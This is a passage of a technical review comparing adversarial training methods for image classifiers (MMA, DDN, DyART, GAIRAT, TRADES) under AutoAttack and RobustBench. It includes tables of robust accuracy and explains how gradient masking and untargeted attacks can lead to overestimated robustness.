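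| MMA-3.0 | 82.1% | 64.2% | 46.4% | 17.9% | 33.5% | 41.6% |
| DDN | 89.1% | 66.5% | 39.0% | 5.0% | 25.7% | 36.2% |

PGD-2.5 has the best average over the five budgets, despite its low clean accuracy. When the average includes clean accuracy, PGD-1.5 and MMA-3.0 are practically tied. MMA-3.0 is 6.3 points better on clean images, while PGD-1.5 is about 2 points better at budgets of 1.0 and 2.0.

Compared with PGD-1.0, MMA-3.0 loses 1.2 points of clean accuracy and 2.5 points at a budget of 0.5, but gains 6 points at 2.0. MMA therefore seems to offer a slightly better trade-off than fixed-budget training when the defender cares about a wide range of attacks. The advantage is much smaller than the ℓ∞ comparison with PGD-16 suggests, and it disappears if only budgets up to 1.0 matter.

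The DDN results help fill a gap in the original evaluation, which had no control network trained with ℓ2 PGD. Under these attacks, the DDN network kept 66.5% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, close to the 67.6% that Rony and colleagues had measured with other attacks, which supports the earlier result. But PGD-1.0, whose training budget equals the cap used in DDN training, is just as robust at 0.5 and 7 points more robust at 1.0. The DDN network's clean accuracy, however, is almost 6 points higher than PGD-1.0's.

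Training with DDN therefore gives results closer to those of training with a smaller fixed budget. The DDN network has the same clean accuracy as PGD-0.5 and is 5.8 points more robust at perturbation size 1.0. This could be a benefit of training on the closest adversarial examples. However, the DDN network is a WideResNet-28-10, with about six times as many weights as the others, and it had 200 epochs of ordinary training first. The size difference alone could explain such a gap.

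Ding and colleagues consider MMA and DDN training similar in ℓ2, and the table supports this. MMA-1.0, whose threshold matches the DDN cap, is within about 1.3 points of the DDN network on clean images and at every budget shown, despite being a much smaller network. Networks trained with higher MMA thresholds are more robust at budgets of 1.0 and above. Raising the DDN cap might have a similar effect, but the comparison includes no DDN network trained with a higher cap on CIFAR-10.

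### MNIST

On MNIST, MMA has a clear advantage in ℓ2, where it enlarged the larger margins without shrinking the small ones. In ℓ∞, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge, it has no advantage over a shared budget that rises gradually to 0.45, which covers the whole test range of 0.1 to 0.4. On CIFAR-10, a shared budget that covers the whole test range reduces clean accuracy far more, even if it rises gradually.

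A network trained on MNIST with a smaller perturbation budget can still be vulnerable to perturbations just beyond that budget. Risse and colleagues plotted error against perturbation size for networks trained with adversarial training and a margin penalty at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. On both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the slope changed near 0.1. They suggest that the networks may have overfit to the training budget, with the decision boundary moving only far enough to resist perturbations of that size. Testing at several budgets can detect this problem, and on MNIST, training with a larger shared budget may avoid it.

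## Results under AutoAttack and RobustBench

Ding and colleagues measured robustness across perturbation sizes with PGD and transfer attacks, while Rony and colleagues used three minimum-norm attacks. Any set of attacks misses some adversarial examples, and it may miss more on some kinds of network than on others. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs the same four attacks with the same settings on every network. On 48 of the 49 published networks they tested, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and on 13 the difference was more than 10 percentage points.

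### The four attacks

AutoAttack runs its attacks one after another, and each attack tries only the images that have survived so far:

1. APGD-CE raises the cross-entropy with a version of PGD that sets its own step size. The first steps are twice as long as the budget. At set checkpoints, the attack halves the step size if too few recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stalled, then continues from the best point so far.
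2. Targeted APGD-DLR uses the same procedure with a different loss, and aims at one wrong class at a time. On CIFAR-10 it tries all nine.
3. Targeted FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that reaches a given wrong class, again trying nine classes.
4. Square Attack changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. It needs no gradients, only the network's outputs for up to 5,000 trial images.

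The DLR loss (difference of logits ratio) is the logit margin with its sign reversed, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. If the true class has a logit of 5 and its closest rivals have 3 and 1, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves this value unchanged. With cross-entropy, the same scaling makes the rivals' probabilities so small that the computer rounds them to zero, and the gradient vanishes. Croce and Hein found this problem in the network of Atzmon and colleagues, whose method enlarges the distance to a boundary point that may not be the closest. APGD-CE lowered the network's accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, but targeted APGD-DLR lowered it to 41.16%.

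### RobustBench

RobustBench is the public leaderboard for AutoAttack results. In the *RobustBench* paper, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues set its CIFAR-10 budgets at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. They exclude networks that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation loop while classifying, because such defences often make attacks harder without making the network much more robust. Each entry needs a public paper, and the maintainers run AutoAttack themselves if they have the network's weights. If another attack finds a lower accuracy, the leaderboard shows that figure too.

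AutoAttack also prints a warning when Square Attack reduces accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient attacks achieved. A gradient-free attack should not normally do better than gradient attacks, so this suggests gradient masking.

### The released MMA and DDN networks

Croce and Hein tested two MMA networks for CIFAR-10 and the network that Rony and colleagues trained with DDN. The MMA networks' clean accuracies and claimed results match those of MMA-32 in ℓ∞ and MMA-1.0 in ℓ2. The table also includes the network that Mądry and colleagues trained with a fixed budget.

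| Network | Budget | Clean | Claimed | AutoAttack | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 84.36% | 47.18% | 41.44% | −5.74 |
| Mądry, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% | −3.00 |
| MMA, ℓ2 | 0.5 | 88.02% | 66.18% | 66.09% | −0.09 |
| DDN, ℓ2 | 0.5 | 89.05% | 67.6% | 66.44% | −1.16 |

The ℓ2 claims hold up. Rony and colleagues appear to have used only 1,000 test images, so sampling error alone could explain the 1.16-point drop.

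In ℓ∞, MMA loses the slight lead it had at 8/255. Its claimed accuracy was about the same as that of the Mądry network, but under AutoAttack it is 2.6 points behind, and its clean accuracy is lower too. (The Mądry network is considerably larger.)

Ding and colleagues' attacks found about as many adversarial examples as AutoAttack did on a TRADES network. They measured 52.92% robust accuracy at 8/255, and what appears to be the same network had 53.08% under AutoAttack at the nearly identical budget of 0.031. On MMA-32, however, their attacks missed adversarial examples that AutoAttack found for almost 6% of the test images. TRADES's lead over MMA-32 therefore grows from about 6 points to about 12 under AutoAttack.

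The ℓ2 results also include networks trained with a fixed budget. A ResNet-50 trained with ordinary ℓ2 PGD reached 90.83% clean accuracy and 69.24% under AutoAttack. A ResNet-18 trained with PGD and early stopping reached 88.67% and 67.68%. Both are smaller than the DDN network and more robust at the leaderboard's budget of 0.5, so training on the closest adversarial examples shows no advantage over a fixed budget there. However, DDN training used perturbations of up to 1, and a test at 0.5 doesn't measure robustness to larger perturbations.

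### Why the ℓ∞ result fell further

Croce and Hein ran each attack separately, and the resulting accuracies, shown in the table, narrow down the cause. Untargeted APGD-DLR and untargeted FAB had five random restarts, and APGD-CE had none.

| Attack | MMA, ℓ∞ | Mądry, ℓ∞ | MMA, ℓ2 | DDN, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 50.12% | 44.75% | 66.21% | 66.59% |
| APGD-DLR, untargeted | 50.26% | 46.03% | 66.53% | 67.02% |
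| APGD-DLR, targeted | 41.74% | 44.28% | 66.09% | 66.44% |
| FAB, untargeted | 47.18% | 45.41% | 66.43% | 66.81% |
| FAB, targeted | 42.47% | 44.75% | 66.33% | 66.74% |

Targeting each wrong class in turn lowers the ℓ∞ MMA network's accuracy under APGD-DLR by 8.5 points. It changes the accuracy of the Mądry network by less than 2 points and that of the two ℓ2 networks by less than 1.

Changing the step size or the loss of an untargeted attack barely lowers the MMA network's accuracy. Six versions of PGD on the cross-entropy loss left it with 49.7% to 50.6% accuracy, close to the 50.20% that Ding and colleagues measured with white-box PGD. The Carlini–Wagner loss left it with slightly more. Ding and colleagues therefore ran PGD properly, but it was the wrong test for this network.

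An untargeted attack raises the loss in the steepest direction, which often leads towards one wrong class. It can get stuck where that class still scores below the true one, even though the perturbation budget allows an image that the model would assign to a third class. A targeted attack tries every class, so it is less likely to miss such an image.

Croce and colleagues also found that the MMA network is overconfident, meaning that it gives its predictions higher probabilities than their accuracy justifies, while most ℓ∞-robust networks on the leaderboard are underconfident. Overconfidence can flatten the cross-entropy and weaken PGD, but it probably isn't the main cause here, because the untargeted DLR loss, which ignores the scale of the logits, does no better.

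MMA's training attack, AN-PGD, is also untargeted. It may find the boundary with one class when the boundary with another is closer, and training then pushes away the farther boundary instead of the nearer one. Fixed-budget training also uses untargeted PGD, but it depends less on the attack succeeding. This explanation is plausible but untested, and training MMA with a targeted attack would test it directly.

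It is less clear why the ℓ2 network doesn't have the same problem. Besides the norm, the two networks differ in their hinge threshold, which is four times the test budget in ℓ∞ but only twice in ℓ2. The ℓ2 test is also milder, removing a quarter of the network's correct predictions, compared with half in ℓ∞. None of the five ℓ2 networks that Croce and Hein tested on CIFAR-10 lost more than about 2 points when the attack switched from untargeted to targeted APGD-DLR, so untargeted attacks may work better at this ℓ2 budget.

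### Why the SPSA check missed the problem

Ding and colleagues checked for gradient masking with SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from how the network's output changes under small random perturbations. They ran it on 100 images and found no sign of masking.

With so few images, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is 5 points, about as large as the overestimate. But more images would probably not have helped. Square Attack doesn't use gradients either, and it left the MMA network with 55.53% accuracy on all 10,000 test images, more than PGD did. A gradient-free attack can expose a network whose gradients are useless, but the MMA network's gradients work well enough once the attack has a target class, so replacing them with estimates doesn't address the weakness.

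The RobustBench warning has the same limitation, because it depends on Square Attack beating the gradient attacks. In 2021 the leaderboard had flagged only one network, which was not trained with MMA. The transfer attacks were more useful, accounting for 3 of the nearly 9 points between Ding and colleagues' white-box result and AutoAttack's.

### Five budgets with one training setup

Xu and colleagues compared DyART with seven other methods under AutoAttack at five ℓ∞ budgets, using WideResNet-28-10 networks trained on CIFAR-10. MART treats misclassified and correctly classified images differently, and AWP perturbs both the network's weights and the images during training. MAIL-TRADES adds MAIL's per-image weights to TRADES.

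| Training | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | 85.65% | 79.08% | 71.24% | 53.20% | 32.94% | 16.12% |
| TRADES | 82.92% | 77.69% | 70.68% | 54.28% | 36.65% | 21.59% |
| MART | 83.37% | 76.58% | 70.19% | 52.91% | 35.16% | 18.80% |
| AWP | 84.27% | 78.33% | 70.82% | 53.92% | 35.24% | 20.40% |
| MMA | 83.22% | 74.24% | 64.42% | 44.02% | 26.45% | 13.78% |
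| GAIRAT | 86.59% | 76.72% | 64.64% | 38.16% | 19.01% | 7.55% |
| MAIL-TRADES | 83.96% | 77.65% | 69.11% | 50.14% | 31.57% | 16.98% |
| DyART | 85.55% | 79.21% | 71.73% | 54.69% | 35.74% | 20.79% |

MMA does worse than fixed-budget training on clean images and at every attack budget. The gap is widest at 8/255, where it is 9 points. It narrows to 2 points at 16/255, but MMA was expected to lead there. In Ding and colleagues' own tests, MMA-32 led PGD-8 by 6.6 points at 16/255, and Xu and colleagues used the same hinge threshold of 32/255.

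A second set of networks, with group normalization instead of batch normalization, gave a similar result. MMA and fixed-budget training had almost the same clean accuracy (85.52% and 85.36%), but MMA had lower robust accuracy at all five budgets, including 38.61% compared with 46.27% at 8/255.

A competitor ran these comparisons, training the MMA networks and choosing every method's settings for the best accuracy at 8/255. The shared training recipe, which includes weight averaging and early stopping, may also suit fixed-budget training better. It brought the fixed-budget network to 53.20%, 9 points above the older Mądry network. The MMA network is only 2.6 points above the released MMA-32, even though it is also much larger. Early stopping used a 20-step PGD attack to select checkpoints, which could lead to a poor choice for MMA if PGD overestimates this network's robustness as much as it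 did for MMA-32.

The size of MMA's deficit is therefore uncertain. The evidence that MMA trails at 8/255 is stronger, because the independent test of the released networks also found it behind. At the other budgets, the only evidence comes from Xu and colleagues.

### Is a single budget an unfair test?

Defenders of margin methods can reply that a leaderboard with one budget doesn't measure what these methods optimise. Croce and colleagues partly accept this, noting that MMA aims at "input-adaptive robustness" rather than robustness within a single radius. They mark such differences in the leaderboard's footnotes.

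Comparing methods across several budgets is reasonable in principle, because their ranking can change with the budget. For example, DyART beats TRADES by 0.4 points at 8/255, but TRADES is ahead at 12/255 and 16/255. MMA, however, trails fixed-budget training at all five budgets, so any average of these results with positive weights would also put MMA lower.

The mean margin, which MMA aims to maximize, leads to the same conclusion. Linear interpolation between the measured accuracies, with larger margins counted as 16/255, gives a mean of about 7.3/255 for MMA and 8.3/255 for fixed-budget training. Margins beyond 16/255 are unlikely to close this gap, because even if the fixed-budget network had none, MMA would have to keep its full 13.78% accuracy at 16/255 up to about 23/255 to reach the same mean.

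A different threshold seems unlikely to make up the difference, though MMA's average might improve with settings that weren't chosen for 8/255. A threshold of 32/255 already gave the best average of the three in Ding and colleagues' main test, and lowering it there reduced accuracy at 16/255.

DyART does better by this measure. Its mean margin up to 16/255 is 8.6/255, slightly above fixed-budget training and level with TRADES. Its lead over fixed-budget training grows from 0.1 points at 2/255, which is within the variation between runs, to 4.7 points at 16/255. The improvement over the whole range is modest, and DyART's own authors ran the tests.

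### How much DyART's settings matter

Xu and colleagues also trained DyART with other values of α (which gives small margins more weight), the threshold r₀, and λ (the overall weight of the margin loss). The table compares some of these networks with TRADES.

| Training | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.92% | 77.69% | 70.68% | 54.28% | 36.65% | 21.59% |
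| α = 0, r₀ = 16/255, λ = 1,000 | 85.10% | 78.68% | 71.67% | 54.78% | 36.26% | 21.55% |
| α = 3, r₀ = 16/255, λ = 1,000 (main result) | 85.55% | 79.21% | 71.73% | 54.69% | 35.74% | 20.79% |
| α = 8, r₀ = 16/255, λ = 1,000 | 86.36% | 79.84% | 72.29% | 53.93% | 35.06% | 20.08% |
| α = 3, r₀ = 20/255, λ = 400 | 84.51% | 78.26% | 70.65% | 54.24% | 37.28% | 22.95% |
| α = 5, r₀ = 32/255, λ = 500 | 81.52% | 75.58% | 68.03% | 53.50% | 38.41% | 26.30% |

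With α = 0, every margin below the threshold counts equally, as in MMA's hinge. The network trained this way is about as robust at 8/255 as the one in the main result, so giving small margins priority doesn't explain DyART's advantage there. DyART with a plain hinge therefore also beats MMA by more than 10 points. This gap must come from other differences, such as the scaling of the margin gradient, the search for boundary points with FAB, or the much larger weight on the margin loss, but no experiment separates their effects.

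Raising α to 8 mainly increases accuracy on clean images and at small budgets but reduces robustness at large budgets. The effect is stronger on Tiny ImageNet. With a threshold of 32/255, raising α from 0 to 5 increased clean accuracy from 46.19% to 49.71% and left accuracy at 8/255 at about 18%. DyART's main version beat fixed-budget training, TRADES and MART on this dataset, both on clean images and at all five budgets, although the comparison didn't include MMA.

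The threshold matters more at large budgets. With r₀ = 20/255 and λ = 400, DyART does better than TRADES on clean images and at 2/255, 12/255 and 16/255, and about equally well at 4/255 and 8/255. This is better evidence of robustness across perturbation sizes than the main result. But Xu and colleagues report a dozen DyART settings for this architecture and only one for TRADES, trained at 8/255. Training TRADES with larger perturbations might have improved its results at 12/255 and 16/255 too.

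Besides measuring single updates, Xu and colleagues tracked the decision boundary through entire training runs of a ResNet-18. DyART consistently moved the boundary towards vulnerable images less often than fixed-budget training did, though it never entirely stopped doing so.

DyART takes more computation than fixed-budget training. On a ResNet-18, one DyART update with 20 search steps took 1,171 milliseconds, compared with 531 for a fixed-budget update with ten PGD steps. DyART also sometimes failed when the initial period of ordinary training used a low learning rate, and networks with batch normalization needed a limit on the length of the gradient.

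### GAIRAT and the scale of the logits

GAIRAT, which gives more weight to images that PGD misclassifies in fewer steps, has the highest clean accuracy in the five-budget comparison but the lowest robust accuracy at 8/255 and above. At 8/255, its robust accuracy is 15 points lower than that of fixed-budget training. The GAIRAT paper had reported 53.76% under 20-step PGD, about 7 points more than the corresponding figure for fixed-budget training.

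Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, exposed much of this overestimate with a version of PGD that multiplies the logits by 10 before computing the cross-entropy. The scaling changes the gradient that the attack follows but not the model's predictions, since the highest logit stays the highest. The table shows the accuracies reported for ordinary 20-step PGD and those they measured with the scaled version.

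| Training | PGD, reported | PGD with logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | 46.73% | 52.61% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.79% | 68.63% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% |

Scaling makes the attack weaker on the first two networks and stronger on GAIRAT. Running PGD for longer doesn't reveal the problem, because GAIRAT's accuracy hardly falls even after 200 steps.

Hitaj and colleagues argue that GAIRAT's weights make the network neglect some images, and that scaling up the logits restores gradients that had vanished. The second claim doesn't quite fit, because when gradients vanished in the network of Atzmon and colleagues, the remedy was to divide the logits, and multiplying them would have made the problem worse. GAIRAT's logits may instead be too close together. Suppose three wrong classes have logits of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. The cross-entropy gradient then weights them 40%, 33%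 and 27% relative to one another, so the attack moves in a compromise direction. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises the first class's share to 87%, so the attack moves mainly toward that class.

AutoAttack's targeted attacks also focus on one competing class at a time, and its DLR loss doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. This could explain why Xu and colleagues measured an even lower accuracy of 38.16%, although they trained their own network with a different architecture.

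*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) also claims that its weights, introduced after 30 epochs, reduce robust overfitting, where robustness on test images gets worse late in training. The evidence is a lower error on attacked test images than with standard adversarial training. If those attacks were ordinary PGD, the lower error could be another result of gradient masking.

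MAIL, which weights images by their logit margins, didn't improve robustness either. Adding its weights to TRADES raised clean accuracy by a point but lowered accuracy at 8/255 from 54.28% to 50.14%.

### Re-tests of the adaptive-budget schemes

Xu and colleagues tested friendly adversarial training, which stops PGD soon after the prediction changes, in combination with TRADES. These networks used group normalization.

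| Training | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.67% | 77.72% | 69.38% | 49.29% | 30.25% | 16.42% |
| Friendly training with TRADES | 86.58% | 78.96% | 69.54% | 48.07% | 27.66% | 13.22% |
| DyART | 85.64% | 78.20% | 69.59% | 50.03% | 30.87% | 16.55% |

Stopping early improved accuracy on clean images and at 2/255 but reduced it at 8/255 and above. Zhang and colleagues describe the method's robustness as competitive, which seems fair at 8/255, where it loses 1.2 points. Robustness to larger perturbations falls as clean accuracy rises, so the results don't support their stronger conclusion that a network can be robust without losing clean accuracy. The method doesn't seem to cause the kind of gradient masking found in GAIRAT.

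Neither Croce and Hein nor Xu and colleagues tested IAAT or CAT. The gains reported for IAAT were under 1,000-step PGD, which is still untargeted and could overestimate robustness, as PGD did for MMA-32. Re-testing CAT is more urgent because its accuracy fell by 11.5 points when the attack's loss changed, and AutoAttack varies both the loss and the target.

### Extra data and the leading entries

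DyART reached its highest accuracy with a network trained on 10 million additional images from earlier work by Wang and colleagues (2023). The images were generated by a diffusion model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. The table shows how much they improved DyART's accuracy under AutoAttack.

| DyART training data | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
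| CIFAR-10 | 85.55% | 79.21% | 71.73% | 54.69% | 35.74% | 20.79% |
| CIFAR-10 and generated images | 93.69% | 89.08% | 82.72% | 63.89% | 42.34% | 22.84% |

The generated images raised accuracy at 8/255 by 9.2 points. Without them, DyART led TRADES by only 0.4 points. Xu and colleagues didn't train a fixed-budget network on the same images with the same schedule, so the 63.89% accuracy shows the value of the data, not the margin loss. They note that Wang and colleagues trained for more epochs, possibly with larger batches, and that DyART might improve with a similar schedule or more tuning.

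At 16/255, the generated images added only 2 points. Raising DyART's threshold to 32/255 without extra data gave 26.30%, 3.5 points more than the network with the generated images. The extra data helped most at small and medium budgets, while robustness to large perturbations depended more on which margins the training loss rewarded.

In 2021, Croce and colleagues observed that the best entries on the RobustBench leaderboard were still variants of PGD adversarial training, improved with extra data, early stopping and weight averaging. None of these improvements sets a separate perturbation budget for each image.
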